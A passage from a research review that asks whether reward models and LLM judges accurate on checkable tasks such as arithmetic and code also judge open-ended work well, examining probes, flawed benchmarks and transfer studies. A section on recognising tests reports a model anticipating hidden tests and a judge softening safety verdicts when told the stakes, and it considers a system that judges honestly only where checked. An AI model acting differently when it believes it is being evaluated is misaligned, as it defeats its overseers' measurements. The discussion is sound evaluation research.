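One unsupervised probe is trained to give confident, opposite scores to the same claim followed by "yes" and by "no". Another uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which such pairs differ most. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The team also combined the two approaches, pooled many probes, and trained some prompts and probes on the true labels to see what was achievable.

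The researchers took school arithmetic problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and altered the prompt to draw attention to one of the two at random, so that something other than truth would stand out. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of the solution mostly lowered it by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's endorsement lowered accuracy more because it is more prominent to the model.

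They found a similar pattern in real political statements, each labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except pooled PCA probes gave verdicts that matched the statement's leaning better than its accuracy. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and Ghahroodi, 2026) reports a related weakness in six prompted LLM judges, whose verdicts on both factual answers and creative writing shifted when the researchers attached irrelevant labels.

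The second group of datasets had unbalanced training examples. In one, each item was a series of ten commands an AI agent had issued to a computer, and in some series the agent downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. The researchers made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples safe, then tested whether each method scored safe series above malicious ones. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe series scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. It works like pairwise accuracy, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, except that the two items can come from different tasks.

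When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model. This is evidence that something learned from comparing numbers can carry over to spotting malicious commands, and it is about the most encouraging result in the study for anyone hoping to rely on checkable tasks. It doesn't show that the probe works with unbalanced training, because the probe never used those examples. On the 8B model, however, the same probe scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that an unsupervised probe reached after balanced training.

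A weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe series of commands, but in none of the malicious ones. A method that picked up the weaker model's style could therefore look better at detecting danger than it was. The researchers report this imbalance but don't measure how much it contributed to the scores.

Unbalanced training data didn't always hurt accuracy. On the arithmetic problems, two unsupervised probes did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, as expected, but did as well as usual or better when trained only on wrong ones. So even a team that knows its examples are unbalanced can't easily predict how much the imbalance will hurt.

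The last dataset mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give right solutions very high scores, wrong ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. Confident scores are spread out and uncertain ones cluster in the middle, so the researchers measured confidence by comparing the spreads. Write $G$ for the scores on arithmetic, $P$ for the scores on opinions, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. The relative confidence on arithmetic is

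$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

If a method scores both kinds of claim the same way, the result is 0.5. If the averages are equal but the opinion scores have a quarter of the variance, it is 0.8. Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method got below 0.6, so their scores were about as confident on political opinions as on arithmetic, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. A blog post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), also reports that the method with self-labelled examples ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

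Combining and pooling methods helped in places but not reliably. It is less clear how much of this applies to reward models. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining a language model, but the team tested prompts and probes without retraining the model. A fully trained reward model might ignore the professor, or it might have learned from human raters to defer to him. Some of the datasets are also artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge. Arithmetic and political opinions look so different that a few methods only separated one from the other. The study shows that a method can do well on a tidy test set and much worse when the set loses one convenient feature, but not how large the drop would be for any particular reward model.

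### Checkers make mistakes too

The answer key for a checkable task can be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, choosing ones that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is at least 16% of the full benchmark, as OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems.

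One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original programmer's fix but not in the task description, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In other cases, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. A forum post, *swe bench pro is even worse*, describes an independent audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The two estimates measure slightly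 different things, because OpenAI also counted solvable tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

Checkable tasks in mathematics can also contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On 12 June, it released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set.

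These audits examined tests of models that write answers, but the same faults would distort a test of a reward model. Suppose a team draws 100 pairs of programs, each with one program that passed the checker's tests and one that failed. In 84 pairs, the checker is right. In 12 pairs, both programs are correct, but one failed because it used an unexpected function name. In the other 4, the program that passed is an incomplete fix and the one that failed is correct.

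A perfect reward model agrees with the checker on the 84 sound pairs, about 6 of the 12 ties and none of the 4 pairs with reversed labels, so it scores 90%. The team concludes that the model misjudges one pair in ten. A second reward model is equally good on the 84 sound pairs but favours the function names in the original fix, perhaps because that fix was in its training data. It agrees with the checker on all 12 ties and scores at least 96%. The test ranks it above the perfect model because it has learned the checker's quirks, which won't help it judge research plans. If the team then trains a reward model on the checker's verdicts, each of the 4 reversed labels will lower the score that model gives a correct program.

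Wrong labels matter more as reward models improve. If 4% of labels are wrong, they account for a small part of the mistakes made by a model that scores 70%, but possibly most of those made by a model that scores 95%. A team should have someone read the pairs the model got wrong before using the remaining errors to estimate how often it will misjudge plans.

### Recognising a test

A capable model may also be able to tell a test from real use. Test questions tend to be self-contained, follow familiar formats and have definite answers. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a SWE-bench problem whose tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, the model's written reasoning included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior." GPT-5.2 was writing code rather than judging it, but developers build LLM judges from the same kind of model.

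A judge that recognised a test would be a problem only if it then judged differently. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) shows that telling a judge the purpose of an evaluation can change its verdicts. Three LLM judges labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, first with neutral instructions and then with one extra sentence about what would happen to the model under evaluation. The largest change came from a DeepSeek-R1 judge on subtly harmful responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. A few of the other changes went in the opposite direction.

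Gupta and colleagues also searched that judge's written reasoning for references to the consequences and found none in 4,560 verdicts, an "evaluation recognition rate" of zero. The search used keywords, so it could find only what the judge wrote down. The prompt also stated the stakes, so the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would recognise a test without being told. But it does suggest that a team couldn't rule out the problem by reading the judge's explanations.

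Testing a reward model in more domains wouldn't rule out the possibility that it responds to signs that an answer is checkable. Every added domain must have a checker, so it will probably show those signs too. Carlsmith recommends studying how AI systems carry over what they learn from easier tasks to harder ones, but he excludes systems that deliberately manipulate the evidence. Such a system could judge honestly only where it expected someone to check, and it would get the same test scores as a system that judged honestly everywhere.

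## Do reward models that pick correct answers also pick good open-ended ones?

Open-ended tasks have no checker, but researchers can treat readers' preferences as ground truth and compare the same reward models' scores on checkable and open-ended tasks. The results so far support limited transfer. A reward model that does terribly on checkable tasks will probably do terribly on open-ended ones. Among models that do fairly well on checkable tasks, the order often changes on open-ended ones, and a model with a good score on checkable tasks can score near 50% on open-ended ones.

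### The best evidence for transfer

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark built by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first contains pairs of right and wrong answers from five automatically graded benchmarks, and the second contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and choose the answer they prefer from two unnamed models.

Malik and colleagues ran 17 reward models on both halves. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.93, where 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. This seems promising for anyone who wants to choose a reward model for open-ended chat by testing it on mathematics and code.

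However, the researchers deliberately made three of the 17 reward models bad by training them on data in which the chosen and rejected answers were swapped. The worst scored 40% on correctness and 36% on the votes. The other 14 have similar scores, and the three bad ones are so far from them that they largely determine the slope of the fitted line. Without those three, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is 0.63.

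A fall of that size is what we should expect from narrowing the range. Suppose that accuracy on the votes depends partly on accuracy on correctness and partly on everything else. Let $s$ be the spread that correctness accounts for, divided by the spread that everything else accounts for. Then the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}.$$

A correlation of 0.93 corresponds to $s \approx 2.5$. Leaving out the three bad models cuts the standard deviation of the correctness scores from 5.6 to 2.0 percentage points, so $s$ falls to about 0.9 and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.67, close to the actual 0.63. The link between the two halves may therefore be just as real among decent reward models, but they differ so little in correctness that other influences nearly hide it.

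This doesn't help a team choosing between decent reward models, which is the choice most teams face. Two of the 17 scored nearly the same on the votes, at 63.2% and 63.4%, even though they scored 64.6% and 58.8% respectively on correctness.

The votes also cover some checkable tasks. Of the 16,038 votes, 2,564 are on mathematical prompts, and a user who knows the right answer will tend to vote for it. Part of the correlation is therefore between one set of checkable tasks and another.

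### Ranking versus level of accuracy

Even if reward models' scores on checkable and open-ended tasks were perfectly correlated, the best model could still judge open-ended tasks poorly. In an invented example, five reward models score 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% on programs and, in the same order, 51%, 52%, 53%, 54% and 55% on research plans. The correlation is 1, so a team that picks the model with the best score on programs also gets the best one for plans. But that model picks the worse plan 45% of the time.

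RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models and covers chat, safety and reasoning. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between RewardBench scores and accuracy at predicting Chatbot Arena votes. One model scored 88.9% on RewardBench but 63.2% on the votes. Among the 14 decent models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 14 to 27 points, so a team couldn't convert one score into the other by subtracting a fixed amount.

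Some of that gap exists because people disagree about which answer is better, so nothing can predict every vote. A panel of LLM judges agreed with 68.6% of the votes, the highest rate among the entries Frick and colleagues tested. To know whether 63% is poor or nearly as good as possible, we would need to know how often two users shown the same two answers would vote the same way.

### What happened when users ranked the resulting policies

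Developers want a reward model that trains a better policy, and agreement with votes is only a step towards that. Frick and colleagues tested this directly. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and had nine well-regarded reward models each score all the answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and another of the 16 became the rejected one. The researchers then trained nine copies of the small model, one for each reward model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Everything except the reward model stayed the same.

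For six days in September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three unaltered models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, which the researchers converted into chess-style ratings. The best policy scored 1216, up from 1178 for the small model before training. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below 1178, although the differences were within the margin of error. So several reward models that had done well on an established benchmark produced no improvement that users could detect.

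Plain pairwise accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes predicted the users' ratings better than any of the correctness measures. Among the five checkable benchmarks, mathematics was the best predictor. The published scores give a correlation with the ratings of about 0.75 for accuracy on mathematics, 0.41 for Python problems and 0.16 for following instructions. The reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the right program in only 44% of the Python pairs, which is worse than guessing, but it still produced the third-best of the nine policies.

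When the researchers split the votes into categories such as coding and hard prompts, they found that a reward model's accuracy in its lower-scoring categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. If they are right, a good average over many checkable domains is less reassuring than it looks, since the weakest domain might be one that nobody can test.

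All of these correlations are based on only nine reward models, so the usual 95% confidence interval around the researchers' main correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also point out that their experiment used one small policy and one training method.

Frick and colleagues report that, among these nine top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower ratings from users. This doesn't show that accuracy on RewardBench does harm, because the researchers picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a correlation can easily have the wrong sign when the range of scores is narrow. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to a popular benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect some such tuning, because scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik's team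 trained.

A judge's accuracy in one checkable domain can also be a poor guide to its accuracy in another, or even in the same domain with a different grading prompt. The Claude 3.5 judge scored 86% on mathematics and 54% on Python problems with one prompt, but 63% and 52% with another.

### Choosing answers and training policies

Malik and colleagues also found that their own benchmark largely predicts how useful a reward model is for best-of-n sampling. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers, the models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose.

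But six of the seven tasks in that experiment had checkable answers: two sets of mathematics problems, reasoning puzzles, factual questions, Python problems and precise instructions. Only AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares chat responses, is open-ended. So the 0.87 mostly shows that success on checkable tasks predicts success on other checkable tasks. Even among checkable tasks, scores on the benchmark's mathematics questions strongly predicted performance on mathematics and coding, while scores on its questions about staying on topic predicted performance on the other tasks less well.

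The results were less clear for reinforcement learning. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Nine of the reward models came from the same model family as the policy, had seen similar prompts in training and were at least decent. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 68, but the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. Above a fairly low threshold, a more accurate reward model made no visible difference.

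Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score also chose the best answers in best-of-n sampling. But when it was used for training, it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. It came from a different model family than the policy, and the researchers found such mismatches hurt training badly.

Across all 17 reward models, benchmark scores and trained-policy scores correlate at 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, the correlation is −0.72. The negative sign comes mainly from five mismatched reward models with high benchmark scores. Among the nine matched ones, the relation is roughly flat. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training a good policy.

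*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar reversal in creative writing. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of texts than judges that answered at once, but they produced worse policies. The gold judge that graded those policies was also an answer-at-once model from the same family, so part of the reversal may only reflect similar judges giving similar scores.

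### Creative writing with the errors taken out

In ordinary chat, the better answer is often the one without a mistake, so a reward model can agree with readers fairly often just by spotting errors. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove that shortcut. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at least one point, if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

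The researchers tested three kinds of judge. Four scalar reward models, which give a number directly, averaged 52.7%, and fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Three reasoning reward models, which write out an assessment before choosing, did better, with a reported 81.8%. The researchers conclude that current methods mostly teach reward models to detect objective errors, and that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

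The drop appears within individual reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 73% on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, where guessing gives 25%, and 61% on the correctness pairs collected by Frick and colleagues. On creative writing, it scored 53% in English and 52% in Chinese. The hypothetical visible-error detector would show a similar drop if the visible errors were removed.

The claim about reasoning is much weaker. The 81.8% is the English score of one reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%. Averaging the three models' scores across both languages, as the paper does for the scalar models, gives 64.6%. One of the two weaker models is the same size as RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B and also reasons before answering, but it scored 25 points lower in English, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.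 Among the LLM judges, the researchers found almost no relation between reasoning ability and accuracy.

"Near chance" is also a loose description of the scalar reward models. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, about the same as the second-best reasoning model and far too high to be luck. The 52.7% average includes that score and two English scores of 46.8%, from AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B. These are unrelated reward models of very different sizes, yet their rows match to the decimal in seven of eight genres and differ only in the eighth, at 48.0 and 49.0. One row is probably a copying error. This has little effect on the average, since each row is only an eighth of it, but the English result for at least one of the two models is unreliable.

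The paper emphasizes how much scores vary between genres. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the genre has 11 pairs, although the paper gives 20 as the minimum per category. A score of 18.2% would then be 2 out of 11. A reward model that guessed at random would score at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in 15. With so many models and genres, a few such results are unsurprising.

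The result for English scriptwriting is harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 14 LLM judges preferred the annotators' choice in fewer than half of the pairs, though there appear to be only 23 pairs. Those pairs may be unusual, but if the judges share a taste in scripts that experts don't, a majority vote among several judges would agree with experts even less often than a single judge would.

The preferred texts are also longer on average, at 1,450 words in English compared with 840 for the rejected ones. The Chinese texts differ in the same direction. A judge that always picked the longer text might beat 50%. None of the 21 models compared is a length-only baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 81.8% a preference for length could explain.

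### How high could anyone score?

Removing objective flaws also makes the pairs harder than ordinary ones, for people as well as reward models. Ying and colleagues compare a score of 52.7% on these pairs with 95% on an older benchmark, but the two sets differ in difficulty as well as domain. Scores on a set of programs would also fall if someone removed all the easy pairs.

The labels are less certain as well. The requirement that two of three annotators agree sounds strict, but if all three have a preference, at least two of them must agree. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of qualified readers would prefer text A. The chance that a majority of three randomly chosen readers prefers A is

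$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

A reward model that always picked the text most readers prefer would then score 78%, and a score of 62% would look better. The highest achievable score may be above 78%, because the researchers also required a gap between the two texts' scores. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6. The paper describes measuring agreement between annotators during their training but doesn't report the result.

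Newer judges do slightly better on these pairs. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them on 526 items sampled from WritingPreferenceBench. They also gave the same judges a checkable task, deciding whether the final answer of a long piece of reasoning was correct. The table shows some of their results when the judges had neither a scoring guide nor a reference answer.

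| Judge | Creative writing | Checking a final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 61.6% | 49.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 40.2% |

Of the seven judges, GPT-5.2 was the best at checking answers and second-worst at judging writing. The judge with the top writing score was second-worst at checking answers. The correlation between the two scores is slightly negative, about −0.2, but seven judges are too few to distinguish that from zero. The writing pairs come from the same dataset, so this comparison relies on the same labels and doesn't test whether they are right.

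A reference answer raised every judge's score on the checkable task, often by a large amount. GPT-4o-mini went from 40% to 80%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 60% to 89%. Creative writing has no reference answer, but the researchers could supply a scoring guide for both tasks. On writing, the guide raised GPT-5.2's score by about five points and left the other judges' scores about the same or slightly lower. Teams that give a judge reference answers when measuring its accuracy should expect it to lose that advantage on open-ended tasks.

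Accuracy can also vary a lot within a single open-ended domain. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a widely used method of scoring stories and found that it picked the preferred story 94% of the time when language models had written both, but only 54% when a person had written one. Even results from open-ended tasks, measured against human preferences, may not hold for texts by different writers.

### When "better" depends on the reader

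Unlike the studies above, which gave each pair one label for everyone, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions where the better answer depends on who is asking. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of things the user wanted from an answer. For example, one user asking about a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the user's points and another that deliberately avoided them.

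The reward models received the question and the two answers but no information about the user. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas. Given each user's list, it scored between 98% and 99%.

Ma and colleagues explain that it was possible to score 76% without knowing who was asking because many personal wishes overlap with what most people want. Talking to your supervisor, for example, is sensible advice for almost anyone with a problem at work. Another reason is that the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. Human raters scored them 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although the researchers describe the two sets of answers as equivalent in these respects.

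The near-perfect scores with the list suggest that knowing what the reader wants is harder than checking whether an answer provides it. But the scores probably make checking look easier than it is. The same model had written the answers to follow or avoid that list, so the differences between them may be plainer than those between two ordinary answers.

Better judgement can't fully make up for not knowing which answer a particular person prefers. If 60 of every 100 people who ask a question prefer answer A and the rest prefer B, a reward model that gives each answer one fixed score can satisfy at most 60 of them. Tests on checkable tasks can't reveal this limit, because the right answer to an arithmetic problem is the same for everyone.

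Adding the user's earlier questions to the reward model's prompt generally lowered its accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when the researchers trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes and supplied that list instead.

Ma and colleagues give only weak evidence for their further claim that their benchmark predicts which reward models lead to better personalised answers. They compared six reward models, and the correlation between the benchmark ranking and the ranking by answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark accuracy in all three subject areas, yet it came second for answer quality in both uses.

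## Does training on checkable tasks improve judgement on uncheckable ones?

The comparisons so far scored finished reward models on two kinds of task. Developers can also train a reward model on checkable tasks, where they can reward correct verdicts, and then use it to judge essays or research plans. The claim that skill transfers, so that training a reward model on programs makes it better at judging plans, is easy to confuse with the representativeness assumption. That assumption is that test scores transfer, so that a team can work out the error rate on plans from the error rate on programs.

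The earlier toy model shows that a reward model's skill at spotting errors can transfer fully from programs to plans while barely improving its accuracy on plans. Suppose the reward model guesses unless a visible error settles which answer is better, and training raises its accuracy on pairs with such an error from 60% to 90%, for programs and plans alike. As before, visible errors settle 90% of program pairs and 6% of plan pairs. Overall accuracy then rises from 59% to 86% on programs, but only from 50.6% to 52.4% on plans. A team that expected 86% accuracy on plans would overestimate it by about 34 percentage points.

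Scores on checkable tasks can also predict how well reward models judge uncheckable ones, even if training on the checkable tasks doesn't improve that judgement. For example, if reward models built from larger language models judge both programs and plans better, a team could use scores on programs to choose between a large one and a small one to judge plans.

Evidence that skill transfers still gives some support to the claim about scores. It suggests that a reward model uses some of the same abilities in both domains, so its two error rates are probably related. To estimate the error rate on plans from the error rate on programs, a team would also need to know how much accuracy on plans improves for each point gained on programs, and have reason to think this rate holds for its own reward model. In the example, a 15-point gain on programs comes with a one-point gain on plans.

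### Weak labels and strong models

People who judge answers they can't fully check will mislabel some of them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a strong model trained on flawed labels can become more accurate than whoever supplied them. They used a small language model in place of the people. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels and called its performance the ceiling.

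Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap, and one that reaches 62% has recovered a tenth.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts in the three settings. On 22 standard language tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best move, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, where the correct labels were human comparisons of ChatGPT answers, students usually recovered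 about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

The remedies didn't carry over well either. The most successful on the language tasks was an extra training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The researchers report results for this method only on the language tasks. Another method, bootstrapping, trains a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. It helped a lot on chess, a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

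Reward modelling did improve when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Recovery reached 30–40% when they also stopped training when the student did best on the correct labels, which they call cheating because it can't be done without those labels.

The student always did the same kind of task in training and in testing, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. It does show that a training method can do worse on reward modelling than its results on the language tasks would suggest. Burns and colleagues list the reason for the difference as an open question. They point out that the models had probably met many of the language tasks in some form while learning from internet text, which would make those results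 too optimistic.

They also worry that people will be easier for students to imitate than small models are. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during a single pass through the data, as it picked up the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a future student might predict human mistakes very well.

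These results are three years old. Wen and colleagues have since dropped the weak labels, but Canavan and colleagues found that methods of this kind are weaker on untidy test sets.

### From easier mathematics to harder mathematics

A team could give a reward model good labels on only the easy problems, instead of poor labels on every problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, whether the final answer was correct, or both. For levels 4 and 5, the training data contained only the questions.

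The main test of the reward models was weighted voting. The policy solves a problem many times, and each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by its score. Suppose three solutions arrive at 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and two arrive at 15, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. A simple majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15 by 1.1 to 0.5.

Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the best system got 52.5% of the 500 test problems right. Majority voting among 256 solutions, by policies trained on the same easy levels, reached at most 46.0%. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and had it choose the best of 16 programs for harder ones. On interview-level problems, the share of fully correct programs rose from about 3%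 for a single program to about 11%.

The gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller on hard problems. In one set of runs, training raised the policy's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, which is seven more right answers on a test with about 260 hard problems. A policy rewarded only for correct final answers to easy questions reached 14.1% on the hard problems, so the reward model accounts for about two of those seven additional answers. With a different training algorithm and dataset, adding hard questions scored by the reward model lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

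Sun and colleagues also chose the best version of each policy by its accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems, which included hard ones with known answers. A team working on problems that nobody can solve couldn't do this.

Even a perfect result in going from easy to hard problems wouldn't show that a reward model can judge uncheckable ones. A level 5 problem is longer than a level 2 problem and needs more ideas, but a valid step of algebra is valid in both. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, the inputs change but the labelling rule doesn't. The errors are also still in the text, so a reward model that has learned to catch a dropped minus sign in a four-line solution can catch one in a forty-line solution, as long as it can follow the argument.

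A research plan may fail even if no step in it is wrong. Training on easier plans would help with this only if someone had carried out those plans. Training on easier tasks works best when a hard task breaks down into steps that resemble the easy ones. How much of judging a plan can be broken down this way is an open question, and making the mathematics problems harder won't answer it.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

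*Where and What to Reward?* directly compares training on checkable and open-ended tasks, although the researchers trained policies, not reward models. Verifiable-reward training normally uses mathematics prompts and a checker, while training for chat uses open-ended prompts and a reward model. A difference in results could come from the prompts or the reward, so the researchers varied them separately.

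Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that has not been trained as a chatbot, and used the same algorithm and number of prompts (5,000). The prompts came from MATH, a collection of questions on many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a checker or the Skywork reward model, which never saw a reference answer. The table shows some of the results. MATH500 and HumanEval test mathematics and programming with checkable answers. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares the trained model's answers to open-ended prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model.

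| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
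| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training data made little difference on the checkable tests. The policy trained on chat prompts scored 79.2% on MATH500 and the one trained on mathematics with a checker scored 79.8%, a difference of three problems out of 500. Only about 4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The policy trained with the checker did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%.

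Both the prompts and the reward affected results on the open-ended tests. The policy trained on chat prompts with a reward model had twice the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the one trained on mathematics prompts with a checker. Replacing the checker with a reward model added 4.4 points on the mathematics prompts and 12.7 on the many-subject prompts, presumably because answers to the many-subject prompts can differ more in quality in ways a checker ignores.

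Training on mathematics raised the win rate for open-ended answers from 4.3% to 29.9%, but some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. The starting model was not a chatbot, and a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran on until they hit the length limit. After training on mathematics, only 3% did.

When the experiment was repeated with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already worked as a chatbot, training on mathematics with a checker raised its AlpacaEval win rate only from 20.8% to 23.3%, and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Training on chat with the reward model raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%. This experiment is a better guide than the one with a base model to how much improvement developers could expect from training on checkable tasks, because they rarely ask a base model to judge or write anything open-ended.

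The researchers suggest that a reward model with no access to the answers did almost as well as a checker because a strong preference reward model may itself encode aspects of correctness. The Skywork model does to some extent, since it did far better than guessing on the mathematics questions in *RewardBench 2*. People who compare answers tend to prefer the right one when they can tell which it is, so a reward model trained on their choices can be expected to learn something about correctness.

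But this may not be why the chat-trained policy improved at mathematics. Training on 1,000 chat prompts had already raised its MATH500 score to 76.4%, and only about 40 of those prompts would have involved mathematics. The policy may have learned to use abilities it already had, by working through problems in order and giving clear answers. The researchers found fewer reasoning mistakes as well as fewer badly formatted answers, but encouraging care could reduce reasoning mistakes without detailed knowledge of which answers are right. A run that rewarded clear, complete answers, whether right or wrong, would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

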